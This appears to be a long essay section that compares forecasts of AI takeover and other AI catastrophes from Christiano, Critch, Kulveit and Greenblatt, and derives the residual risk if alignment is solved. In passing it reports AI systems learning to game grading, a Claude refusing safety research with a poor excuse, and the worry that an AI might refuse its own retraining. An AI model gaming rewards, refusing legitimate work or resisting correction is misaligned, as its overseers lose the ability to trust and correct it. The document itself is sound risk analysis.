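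They would also need a definition of catastrophe that includes the harms obedient AI makes possible. A permanent dictatorship that kept its subjects alive wouldn't meet the institute's threshold of deaths. The experts considered the spread of authoritarian rule separately. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

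## Paul Christiano's estimates of takeover and other ruined futures

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, whose definition of intent alignment is the best known, published a list of probabilities. Unlike survey respondents, he chose the questions himself. His list separates AI takeover from other disasters and its parts don't overlap, so deriving a residual risk from it takes less guesswork than deriving one from the surveys.

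### What the list contains

People often asked Christiano how likely a really bad outcome from AI was, and he thought different versions of that question had different answers. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems govern the world and that people failed to build systems that share human values or care a lot about helping. Humans might survive a takeover, and the future might not be terrible, but humans would have given up control over it.

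| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but AI systems that they build later do | 7% |
| Most humans die for reasons other than a takeover | 9% |
| People ruin the future in some other way | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

The first two rows add up to his 22% for takeover. The first row covers everything that happens before human cognitive labour is basically obsolete. The 9% covers causes such as more destructive war or terrorism, as a direct result of building AI or during the rapid change that follows. His examples for the last 15% are people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. The total is his estimate of the chance that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

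Christiano put the chance that most humans die in that decade at 20%, with takeover accounting for 11 of those percentage points. On his estimates, most people therefore survive about half of the takeovers. He thinks this is mainly because the AI systems would care about humans a little. *AI Survival Stories* counts AI as aligned whenever it leaves people alive and reasonably free, so some of these takeovers might count as successes under its model.

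More than half of Christiano's 46% (24 points, derived) involves no takeover. The total surprised at least one reader, whose own estimate was 80% to 90% and who had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%. The reader may have been thinking of the takeover figure.

Christiano called the numbers best guesses and asked readers to treat them as having "0.5 significant figures". He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without any new evidence. Only the 15% estimate for takeover by systems that humans build had much to do with his job. He didn't recommend deferring to that estimate, and "definitely" not to the others.

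### Two ways to derive a remaining risk

If no AI system ever takes over, 78 of 100 futures are left, and 24 of them go wrong in some other way. The remaining risk is 24/78, or about 31%. If the systems that humans build are safe but later systems may not be, 85 futures are left. The remaining risk then includes the 7 later takeovers, which makes it 31/85, or about 36%. Both percentages are derived from Christiano's estimates, not stated by him.

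The 36% estimate is for a future in which alignment works for every AI system people build but may fail for the systems that those AIs go on to build. The 31% estimate is for a future in which alignment never fails. On these numbers, making alignment last lowers the risk by only about 5 or 6 percentage points, because most of the remaining risk comes from wars, dystopias and other failures that can happen without a misaligned AI.

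The definition of catastrophe matters more. If only disasters that kill most people count, the risk given no takeover is 9/78, or about 12% (derived). Christiano conceded that he had been imprecise in treating the death of most humans for non-takeover reasons as about as likely as extinction. If survivors rebuilt after a third of those disasters (an invented share), the 31% would fall to 27%.

Christiano's warnings about precision apply most strongly to the 24 points for other disasters, which are guesses about subjects he said he had only thought about in passing. The 31% is more sensitive to those points than to the takeover figure. Raising or lowering the 24 points by half moves it to 46% or 15%, while raising or lowering the takeover figure by half, to 33% or 11%, moves it only to 36% or 27% (all derived).

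### Why neither figure assumes that alignment is solved

Both calculations use the absence of a takeover as a proxy for solving alignment. A takeover could also be absent because nobody built powerful AI, but Christiano's list seems to rule out that case, since it counts the years from when powerful AI is built. Some of the 78 futures may still avoid a takeover without anyone having solved alignment.

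Some of the 22 takeovers may also happen after a solution exists, because a careless developer didn't use it. Christiano thought it unclear whether a mixture of cautious and incautious developers would lead to a takeover. Both derived figures exclude this danger, so they in effect assume that every developer uses the solution.

The estimates also don't specify what the AI is aligned to. Christiano's definition of takeover excludes both AI systems that govern the world and share human values and systems that obey a dictator. The 31% is an average over both kinds of future. It should probably be lower if we assume value alignment, since value-aligned systems would presumably refuse to help build a permanent dystopia, and it may need to be higher if we assume intent alignment.

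Christiano's figures for other disasters also cover only the first ten years after powerful AI arrives, so a coup or a war in the fifteenth year would add to the residual risk but isn't counted in the 31%. His takeover figure is close to a permanent one, because he thought that nearly all the risk of takeover falls within those ten years.

One reader was struck that the danger of people "going crazy" was roughly comparable to the danger of takeover, and suggested that neglected work on it might do a lot of good. The reply was that this danger would probably be much harder to influence, because it comes later, when people have a huge amount of superhuman AI labour to help them. If so, work done today would make little difference to much of the remaining risk, which would depend on what people ask their aligned systems to do.

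### The meaning of "no effort"

The figures on the list already account for the preventive work Christiano expected people to do. When a reader asked about this, he answered that he had taken everything into account, including people's best efforts to avert a disaster.

Another commenter wanted to separate the danger from the response to it, and gave a probability above 95% that things go badly if governance is absent or mostly ineffective. Christiano was less pessimistic. He thought companies might solve the problem because they wanted a good product, or because their staff and leaders were modestly concerned. He first suggested a 50% chance of takeover with no policy effort, compared with 22% given realistic efforts. He then revised the comparison to cover only takeover by the systems that humans build, with a chance of about 50% if nobody makes any effort to avoid it, compared with 15%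 given realistic efforts. If nobody ever made such an effort, he thought an eventual takeover quite likely, "maybe more like 80-90%", provided that nothing else went wrong first.

The condition changed during the exchange. Companies could still work on alignment under "no policy effort", but apparently not under "no effort to avoid takeover". The commenter then explained that they had meant neither, and were assuming that whatever people try would be insufficient. That is close to assuming the disaster, so the commenter's probability of above 95% isn't surprising.

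Christiano called the ambiguity "pretty serious" and doubted that a world with no effort was a fully coherent idea. It is hard to say what such a world would leave out. A company that trains a chatbot to follow instructions is doing some alignment work, even if its goal is to sell a product, and it might have to stop. It might also have to do nothing if a model began deleting customers' files.

Assuming that alignment is solved raises the same difficulty as assuming that nobody works on it. Alignment is closely connected to commerce, regulation and security, and both assumptions leave unclear how much those would change too. Each estimate also has a second condition, since the 80% to 90% is the risk of takeover if no other disaster happens, and the 31% is the risk of other disasters if no takeover happens.

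His answers do help show how far success at alignment is evidence of a competent world. If efforts to prevent takeover never cause one, then of the 85 futures in which the systems that humans build don't take over, 50 would have avoided takeover without any effort, and effort saved the other 35 (derived). Only those 35 give a reason to expect unusual competence at avoiding wars and dystopias as well, because in the other 50 people were lucky that the problem was easy.

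Christiano's other replies support the emphasis on luck. Asked how much his figures depended on research progress, he said they depended mainly on how hard alignment would turn out to be and had little to do with any research then under way. For example, nobody knew whether models trained to answer easy questions honestly would also answer hard ones honestly, or how much intellectual work AI systems would do before they could take over.

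A funder wants to know what would happen if someone made AI safe in the 15 futures where the systems humans build would otherwise take over. The total chance of a ruined future would fall to 31% if none of those 15 were then ruined in another way, and would stay at 46% if all of them were. Conditioning on safe human-built systems gives 36%, which is within that range. If the rescued futures were more dangerous than average and 9 of the 15 still went wrong (an invented number), the total would be 40%.

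### Objections to the risk without takeover

A commenter objected to treating a good future and an irreversibly ruined one as the only possibilities. If AI let one immortal person hold all political power, the commenter argued, whether that rule ever ended would depend on that person's psychology, which nobody can predict. The tyranny might last a thousand years and then give way to something much better. The commenter still thought the risk of such a tyranny was a good reason to slow down and improve the odds, but didn't count it as an irreversible outcome.

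The objection is right about the definition. Christiano didn't say how much of the last 15% was for dystopias, but if 5 of those percentage points (an invented figure) were for tyrannies that eventually end, excluding them would lower the residual risk from 31% to 24%. This would not make anyone safer while those tyrannies lasted, and a reader who considers a thousand years of tyranny a catastrophe would still use the 31% figure.

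Someone who compared their own estimates with Christiano's was more sceptical of disasters without takeover. They thought the world is very robust and that derailing it would take active effort. Halving Christiano's 24 points to reflect this view gives a residual risk of about 15% (derived).

Robustness seems to be a better defence against some of these disasters than others. People have survived many bad ideas and reckless promises, which is some reassurance about driving ourselves crazy or making unwise commitments, although the world changed much more slowly then. There is less reassurance about dictatorship, because would-be dictators do actively try to bring it about, and obedient AI would help them.

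*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives a probability of about 23% that a group of fewer than 25 people will come to control humanity's future, if superintelligence arrives this century and AI systems reliably carry out their controllers' intentions. The second condition amounts to intent alignment with wide adoption. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%.

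On Christiano's list, madness, dystopia and unwise commitments together come to 15/78, or about 19%, if no takeover happens (derived). nonplus's 23% for rule by a tiny group is higher, but the two authors don't necessarily disagree. Christiano counted only futures that people had irreversibly ruined, and control by a few people might be temporary or even benign. nonplus also gives wide ranges and relies on gut estimates, partly fed through a simple model.

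### High risk within three years

Christiano now considers takeover a much more immediate danger than he used to. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) said he had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he warned of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" and gave figures for it, again cautioning that they were neither precise nor stable.

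In November, Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he described the chance as "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as rapidly as possible, and hoped that governments would lower it by slowing development. He gave a figure for the coming year in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

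| Date | Period | Condition | Risk of takeover or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | No fixed limit | Realistic efforts to prevent it | 22% |
| September 2026 | One year | All things considered | 4% |
| September 2026 | Three years | All things considered | 15% |
| November 2026 | Three years | Development as fast as possible | About 50% |
| November 2026 | One year | None stated | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |

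The three-year figure didn't necessarily jump from 15% to 50% in two months, because the second figure assumes that nobody slows down. Even the one-year figure may have changed little, since 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% when measured as a ratio. But Christiano had become more alarmed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. He also worries about how developers train these systems. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that training rewards a high score instead of real help, and that the systems are learning to game the grading.

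Other people can easily drop the conditions when they repeat the figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises the view as a 50% chance that things "end disastrously" if we press ahead as fast as we can. This summary keeps the condition about speed but omits the three years, and it replaces takeover with a phrase that could cover any disaster.

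None of these 2026 statements gives a probability for disasters without takeover, so we can't use them to update the 31%. If the chance of takeover is now 50% and the other disasters still account for 24 of 100 futures, the remaining risk is 24/50, or 48%. For it to stay at 31%, the other disasters would have to account for only about 15 of 100 futures (both results are derived). Anyone who still uses 31% is assuming, without evidence, that the other disasters have become less likely in the same proportion as futures without takeover.

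Faster progress could well make them more likely. Christiano told Patel that a smooth transition was very unlikely if superintelligence arrived within a year, and he put the chance of it arriving that soon at perhaps one in three unless developers slow down. He also thought laboratories' security was too weak to stop others from stealing their systems or methods. A laboratory that had solved alignment might then lose its most powerful technology to a rival that had not, which makes it harder to assume the full adoption behind the 31% and the 36%.

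The distinction between those two figures has also become less clear. In 2023 Christiano could treat the systems humans build and the systems AI builds as successive stages. He now thinks that, within six months of fully automating AI research, the field could make more algorithmic progress than it has in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He thinks no current approach has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will find a solution during that acceleration. People would then have to rely on AI to solve alignment while it was already building its successors.

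## Andrew Critch's estimate of extinction after the first systems stay under control

Christiano's 2023 figures imply a remaining risk of about 31% if no AI takes over. Andrew Critch's 2024 figures imply about 77%, although he counts only human extinction, not dictatorships or other ruined futures that people survive. Critch has worked on AI risk since 2012 and co-founded a company that uses AI to research patients' health questions. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he explains why he works in healthcare even though he expects AI to kill everyone.

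### An 85% chance of extinction

Critch gives humanity a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI and divides the other 85% between two routes to extinction.

| Route to extinction | Probability | When it most likely becomes unavoidable | When the last people would then die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity loses control of one of the first few AGI systems | 35% | Before 2030 (28 of the 35 points) | Before 2040 |
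| Humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AGI afterwards | 50% | 2030 to 2040 (40 of the 50 points) | 2040 to 2050 |

For each route, Critch puts 80% of the risk in the period shown. In a reply to a reader, he quotes a version of the post that gives 80% of 50% as 44%, but the correct figure is 40%.

The two routes don't overlap. If an AI escapes control and then takes over industry, Critch counts the resulting extinction under the first route. So 65 of 100 futures avoid extinction from an early loss of control, and 50 of those 65 end in extinction anyway:

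50 / (100 − 35) = 50 / 65 = 77%

The 77% figure is derived from Critch's two estimates, and he doesn't state it himself. It implies that complete success against the first danger would achieve little by itself. Preventing all 35 of those extinctions would lower the total only from 85% to 77% if the rescued futures then faced the same 77% risk as the others, or to 50% if every rescued future survived (both totals are also derived). Critch still spends a day or more each week on keeping AI under control, but he considers the gradual route to extinction much more neglected.

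Critch describes both dangers but doesn't show how he arrived at the percentages, and his estimates have changed a great deal. In the discussion under his March 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he gave a world takeover by a single AI this century at most about a 3% chance. He gave at least 10% to a race in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humanity dies out. Those numbers imply a remaining risk of at least 10% (derived). The categories aren't quite the same as in 2024, and "at least 10%" is compatible with 50%, but his estimate for an early loss of control is now more than ten times his 2021 maximum for a takeover.

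### How an economy could stop needing people

Critch calls the second route industrial dehumanisation. It starts once AI systems are obedient enough to do any human job on request. He distinguishes a machine economy, the industries that build and maintain machines, from a human economy that serves people but not machines. The machine economy includes mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight, while the human economy includes healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. Machines could in principle run the machine economy without people as workers or customers.

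The 2021 post tells a story of how this might happen. Companies that automate their management negotiate faster and more creatively than their rivals, and they trade more and more with one another. Firms in materials, construction and utilities supply automated factories, which can build almost anything those firms need. Eventually this "production web" can operate without any company outside it. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

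In the 2024 post, Critch also expects 1% to 10% of people to tolerate machines replacing humanity, and expects the change to make those people more powerful until they die too. He uses "successionism" for the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humanity within our lifetimes. Some of these people would care more about their own goals than about humanity's survival, some would dislike humanity, and others would think of AI systems as our children. Humanity would die from pollution, resource depletion, war or all three.

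Critch's evidence for successionism comes from talking to hundreds of colleagues. He thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel comfortable with causing human extinction to serve other goals. That is alarming if true, but it is weak evidence for a 50% forecast. People who say humanity doesn't deserve to survive may feel differently when the water runs out. The other 90% or more would also have to fail to stop the minority, so the forecast depends mainly on whether indifference to human survival gives people a lasting competitive advantage.

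### What the 77% assumes

The 77% is conditional only on humanity not going extinct through losing control of an early AGI. Humanity could avoid that without solving alignment. Critch thinks the main thing that could reduce the 35% is regulation that rigidly prohibits fully automated AI research, so governments might have held the early systems back. Strictly, the 65 futures also include any in which a system escapes without causing extinction. The condition doesn't require AI to be value-aligned, every developer to use an alignment solution, or that solution to keep working for later systems.

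However, Critch's mechanism assumes something close to intent alignment. He writes that the AI systems may well be aligned in the sense that they obey successionist creators or users, and that technical solutions to obedience don't address the decline of the human economy.

In June 2024 Critch had argued more generally that no technical advance in AI safety is safe regardless of the society that uses it. People can use an obedient AI to help write the code for an unsafe one, or ask a truthful AI questions that help them build it. Tools for understanding the inside of a model also help developers improve it faster. Critch argued that alignment advances almost always bring AGI closer, because companies immediately use them to release products and to build better tools for their own engineers. He thought earlier AGI might sometimes be safer, for example if a delay would let more computing power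 accumulate for it to exploit.

If he is right, an intervention that solved alignment could save some of the 35 futures but also speed up the automation that threatens the other 65. The 77% might therefore be too low for a world where alignment was suddenly solved.

A commenter objected that a disaster caused by obedient AI is better described as successful alignment followed by something going wrong. The commenter added that work on obedience is still worthwhile if misspecified goals are a much larger danger than obedience to the wrong people. That is a fair point about whether to do the research, but Critch's estimates don't meet the condition. He assigns 50 percentage points to the danger that remains after the first systems stay under control, and 35 to the earlier danger.

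### If every system did what its owner wanted

Intent alignment would not stop a successionist. An owner who didn't care about human survival could order an automated company to cover farmland with factories, and an obedient company would do it.

It is less clear that the mechanism could work if owners wanted to live. In the 2021 discussion, Critch explained it by competition between companies. A board of directors at first meets its automated chief executive regularly to keep it in line with what the members want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them, even though it may warn that its decisions will match the members' wishes less well. Every board would like the others to stop, but they fail to agree on a way to stop together.

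Christiano replied that such a system is misaligned, and that keeping the owners happy with each decision while drifting further from what they really want is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. He asked why an aligned system would not put as much effort into securing food and oxygen as into building factories. Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that treating a number very close to 1 as exactly 1 is dangerous, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

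The disagreement affects the residual risk because, on Christiano's usage, some of the 50 extinctions happen in futures where nobody solved alignment. Calculating the risk on his usage requires subtracting those futures from both the numerator and the denominator. The table is based on the assumption that alignment counts as solved in all the other futures among the 65.

| Extinctions reclassified as failures of alignment (invented) | Calculation | Remaining risk (derived) |
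|---|---|---|
| None of the 50 | 50/65 | 77% |
| 25 | 25/40 | 63% |
| 40 | 10/25 | 40% |

Reclassifying four fifths of the extinctions still leaves a 40% risk, because Critch expects humanity to survive in only 15 futures. To get a low figure from his estimates, someone would have to reject his forecast as well as his definition.

Christiano's argument against the production-web story in the 2021 discussion is one reason to doubt the forecast. He argued that looking after people costs very little. He estimated that if everyone else reinvests 99% of their income and you reinvest 95%, your share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income reinvested, the fall is about a third (derived). Either way, people could afford to stay alive and still own a good part of a far richer world.

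Critch agreed that the cost is tiny in the long run but thought small advantages could matter early on. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a faction that cares only about efficiency grows too slowly to alarm anyone and makes that culture more productive. The other culture copies it to keep up. Christiano asked why the faction would be better at gaining influence, since people who value human flourishing can also invest for the future. They didn't settle the question. Christiano's argument seems hard to rebut when owners want humanity to survive and invest accordingly, but it assumes that their AI would keep serving that wish while they competed.

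### If every system pursued what is good

Value alignment would obstruct the mechanism more directly, because a value-aligned system would presumably refuse a successionist's orders and would not drain a city's water supply to keep up with a rival company.

A version of the mechanism might still operate if alignment were only approximate. A participant in the 2021 discussion described two AI systems that each give 90% of the weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources. If training has taught them to play strategies that neither can improve on by changing its own strategy alone, and the only such strategies are ruthless competition, they could make the Earth uninhabitable. The participant also saw problems with the example, since AI designed to do what people would approve of would not play that way, and systems that bargain so badly would probably be bad at acquiring resources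 too.

Incomplete adoption looks like a more serious weakness. A developer who wants machines to replace humanity has no reason to install values that forbid it. In a reply under the June 2024 essay, Critch agreed that human flourishing is the main value he wants AI to pursue. But he insisted that nobody can tell whether technical research will serve that value without understanding how people, companies and governments will use the results.

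### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a related danger that doesn't depend on successionists. They also published a version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent citizens whose labour it no longer needs. AI could also give states unprecedented influence over culture, which would make it harder for citizens to organise against them. They conclude that the loss of power would be global and permanent and could plausibly lead to extinction.

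The paper states that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this. In the discussion under Tom Davidson's critical post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit said the argument holds even if AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He said it would not hold if "aligned" meant that AI carried out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. The danger is therefore part of the residual risk under intent alignment but mostly disappears under value alignment.

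Mowshowitz treats this as the second phase of a game, in which humans have survived the first phase but must keep effective control over AI that is more capable than they are in almost every domain. In his 2023 talk, Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, gave another reason to look beyond single systems. He expected people to plug AI into machines and networks they don't understand, with parts owned by different organisations that can't see one another's. Each part could follow its owner's instructions even though no one had chosen what the whole does.

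Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the argument depend on either misaligned AI or a few people seizing power, and guesses that a catastrophe involving neither is ten times less likely than one involving either. Davidson also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that people could deal with many of the problems as they arise.

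Kulveit replied that people can keep a formal title without the power that once came with it. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another commenter pointed out that British kings didn't lose power in a smooth, unnoticed process. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others. On this reading, the history looks more like a violent takeover followed by some prudent surrenders, which is closer to the danger Critch puts at 35% than to the one he puts at 50%.

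One commenter on the gradual disempowerment paper gave about 40% to gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy combined, and about 10% to direct takeover by scheming AI after precautions. If the two don't overlap, the remaining risk is 40/90, or 44% (derived), but unlike Critch's figure it includes futures that people survive. In January 2026 a co-author of the paper wrote for Imagining the Digital Future that complete disempowerment and extinction "could be more likely than not". That estimate covers both sudden and gradual routes, so we can't derive a remaining risk from it.

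### Objections to a slow extinction

A reader of Critch's 2024 post doubted that gradual industrial change would kill people, because technology advanced enough to run an economy without them could also kill them much faster, by accident or on purpose. Critch agreed about extinctions that are complete within a decade, and said that most of those would come from a loss of control. On the slower route, the last people could die as late as 2050, even if extinction becomes unavoidable much earlier.

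His reply allows more time for the process, but he doesn't explain why nobody would use the faster weapons in the meantime. The reader may be right about the cause of death, but the objection is little reason to lower the estimate of the residual risk. If somebody with obedient AI released an engineered virus in 2035, that would also be a catastrophe after the first systems had stayed under control.

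Another reader pointed out that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power. The difficulty would be getting them to agree that extinction was coming and on what to do about it, and AI could help with both. A slow process would leave years to use that help. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they combine a gradual loss of human power with uninterrupted progress in AI. The reader's argument is one reason to think that progress might be interrupted.

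Critch didn't answer this comment, but Carl Shulman had raised a similar objection in 2021. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China accounted for about 40% of the world economy (calculated from Shulman's figures), and they regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers didn't lie about an approaching catastrophe, these governments would learn of it and could force a slowdown. Shulman thought that reasonably effective alignment of each AI with its own user would remove "a supermajority of the risk". If it removed 80% of Critch's 50 percentage points (a share made up for illustration) and humanity survived in those futures, the remaining risk would be 10/65, or about 15%.

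Critch replied with the story of the two cultures, in which each step is too small to make leaders act. This seems weak if leaders have advisers that can add up the steps. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* gave a better answer, suggesting that AI built to satisfy people's preferences won't supply wisdom they lack. If a president would rather not cause trouble or question a cherished belief, an obedient adviser may respect that wish too. Someone replied that people who did listen to their advisers would keep their influence. But if they were only 1% of people, human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold.

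A third objection concerns Critch's remedy, which is to build up businesses that serve people, especially in healthcare, so that human industries keep enough money and political influence to protect themselves. One commenter replied that machines can multiply so quickly that anything specific to humans would soon be a tiny, easily ignored part of the economy. In the commenter's view, people would survive only if machines shared the benefits of their own growth. Intent alignment would protect people only if a significant fraction of all machine activity served human interests, and giving each person an assistant that understood their wishes would not be enough.

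Critch didn't answer this comment either, though he told another reader that humans must, almost by definition, keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction. He gave humanity around a 15% chance of managing it. The objection also changes what full adoption would have to mean, because every developer could use an alignment method and every assistant could obey its user while most factories, mines and power stations belonged to people who didn't care whether others survived.

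## Ryan Greenblatt's estimates at five levels of effort

The 77% derived from Critch's estimates applies to futures in which the first AGI systems don't lead to extinction, regardless of how much effort people put into preventing it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has estimated how much the risk of takeover depends on that effort. He has also given overall probabilities of takeover and of catastrophe, from which readers can derive a remaining risk.

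### From 35% and 50% to a remaining risk

Greenblatt gave his overall probabilities in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (Shlegeris and Greenblatt, 2026), a conversation with his colleague Buck Shlegeris that Redwood released about five months after the recording. He put the chance of misaligned AI takeover at 35% and the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong, including takeover, at about 50%. The other catastrophes include authoritarian takeovers and power grabs by people who do very bad things with the world. He counts anything that massively reduces the value of the future, so people might survive some of these catastrophes.

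On the simplest reading, 35 of 100 futures end in takeover and another 15 in some other catastrophe. The remaining risk is therefore 15 of the 65 futures without a takeover, or 23%. This figure is calculated from the estimates, and it is too low if any takeovers turn out well.

The reason is that Greenblatt excludes from the 50% any takeover in which the AI "ended up being kind of reasonable". If some of the 35 takeovers end that way, they aren't catastrophes, and more than 15 of the 50 catastrophes must have other causes. If a fifth do, 7 takeovers are acceptable, 28 are catastrophes, and the other 22 catastrophes happen without a takeover. The remaining risk is then 22/65, or 34%.

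| Takeovers that turn out reasonable (invented) | Catastrophes without a takeover | Remaining risk (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 in 65 futures | 23% |
| One in ten | 18.5 in 65 | 28% |
| One in five | 22 in 65 | 34% |
| Two in five | 29 in 65 | 45% |

The correction is smaller if Greenblatt had already excluded the acceptable cases from the 35% by saying *misaligned* takeover. Those cases would then come out of the other 65 futures. If there were 7 of them, 58 futures would remain, and the 15 other catastrophes would make up 26% of those. Greenblatt could have meant either. When Shlegeris asked whether the 50% included the 35%, Greenblatt said yes, which favours the smaller correction, but he then mentioned the exclusion as a qualification to the total.

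Christiano's 2023 figures gave 31%, and he counted every takeover as a ruined future. On the first reading, Greenblatt's figures would also give 31% if one takeover in seven turned out reasonable, meaning that people could happily live with it. The apparent gap of eight percentage points may therefore come only from how the two forecasters count such takeovers.

Greenblatt's 50% also leaves out cases in which a few people gain enormous power but later lose it or use it reasonably. Someone who considers any such concentration of power a catastrophe would have to add these cases. If these cases made up 5 of the 100 futures (an invented number), the 34% would rise to 27/65, or 42%. The 50% doesn't include wasted opportunities either, although Greenblatt guesses that even a broadly democratic world under human control would achieve only 10% to 20% of its potential value.

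### How the target changes both figures

The risk of takeover and the risk of a power grab both depend on what developers train AI to do. In a later interview (Patel, 2026), Greenblatt described a range of designs. At one end, AI acts like a loyal agent that does whatever its user wants, within fixed limits. At the other, it acts like a contractor who tries to do a good job but won't be an accomplice to a crime and might report one. The loyal agent is close to intent alignment, while the contractor has some features of value alignment.

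Greenblatt shares the worry that loyal agents would make power grabs easier, because a government would no longer depend on people who might refuse to take part.

He nevertheless considers Anthropic's constitution the worse choice overall. The constitution is a public document that describes how Claude should behave, and it leans towards the contractor. One reason for his view is that failures are harder to recognise in AI that has long-run goals of its own. Greenblatt had heard of cases in which Claude refused to help with safety research and gave a poor excuse. That would clearly be a fault in a purely obedient system, but if the system has its own views about what is good, the developer may not be sure that anything has gone wrong. Greenblatt worries that a highly automated company could ask such a system to retrain itself and be refused.

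This choice can change the remaining risk without making anybody safer. In the example with 22 other catastrophes, if conscientious AI prevented 10 of them but caused 10 more disastrous takeovers (both numbers are invented), the total risk would stay at 50%. The remaining risk would fall from 34% to 12/55, or 22%, because it leaves out takeovers.

Greenblatt also doubted that limits on what AI will do would restrain its most powerful users. He expected governments to override the limits, which would then affect only ordinary people. If he is right, a low remaining risk for value-aligned AI requires political change as well as a technical method, because heads of government would have to accept AI that can refuse their orders.

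### What each plan costs

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, distinguished five levels of political will. At each level, people mainly give up time that they could otherwise use to make AI more capable.

| Plan | Who makes the effort | What the effort provides |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | Ten years for extensive safety work and a slow, controlled increase in AI capabilities |
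| B | The US government | One to three years of lead time for safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months, taken from its lead over rivals, and then a quick and possibly rough handover to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company that is otherwise not very interested | Limited computing power, which the team uses to get safety research out of AI and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
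| E | Almost nobody | Hardly any safety work, so the priority is to build political will |

A handover here means that people delegate safety research, and eventually most decisions, to AI systems.

Greenblatt's estimate of takeover risk rises from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. Every forecast of takeover depends on how much people do to prevent it, but most forecasters give a single number that already includes that effort. Christiano, for example, accounts for people's best efforts in his 22% estimate but doesn't describe them. Greenblatt specifies what each plan requires and from whom, so a reader who expects less cooperation than he does can use his estimate for a lower level of effort.

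An overall figure such as his 35% is an average of the risks at the five levels, weighted by how likely each level is. If the overall risk is 35% and the levels range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, then Plan E's probability can be at most 41%. A higher probability would push the average above 35% even if every other future had Plan A's low risk. By the same reasoning, Plan A's probability can be at most 59%. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 6.8 points. The 41%, 59% and 6.8-point figures are calculated from his estimates.

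Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies. He considers how likely each level is as well as how dangerous it is, so the safest plan isn't necessarily the one where more work would do the most good.

Under Plan A, people could also still ruin the future themselves. The next table is based on the assumptions that every takeover is a catastrophe and that, at every level of effort, 23% of the futures without a takeover end in some other catastrophe.

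| | Takeover | Other catastrophes (derived) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 7% | 21% | 28% (derived) |
| Average over all levels | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| Plan E | 75% | 6% | 81% (derived) |

On this assumption, ten years of international effort lowers the total risk from 50% to 28%, and about three quarters of the remaining risk doesn't come from takeover.

The 23% is unlikely to be the same at every level, though. Governments that can cooperate on AI for ten years are probably less likely to fight one another. If that cooperation halved the 23%, the total under Plan A would be about 18%. Plan B could make power grabs more likely, since a government that secures a lead of up to three years gives its leader an unusually powerful tool.

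Research alone would probably reduce risk by less than the difference between the estimates for Plans E and A, since it wouldn't bring Plan A's international agreement or slower pace of AI development.

### Why Plan A still leaves a risk of takeover

Plan A provides effort but doesn't guarantee success, so the 7% isn't a residual risk. The research question in Bensinger's survey is similar in this respect. Some of the takeovers under Plan A presumably happen because nobody solves alignment, and the residual risk excludes those. Suppose people solved alignment in 90 of 100 Plan A futures, and 2 of the 7 takeovers came afterwards (the 90 and the 2 are invented). Takeover would then contribute 2/90, or about 2%, to the residual risk.

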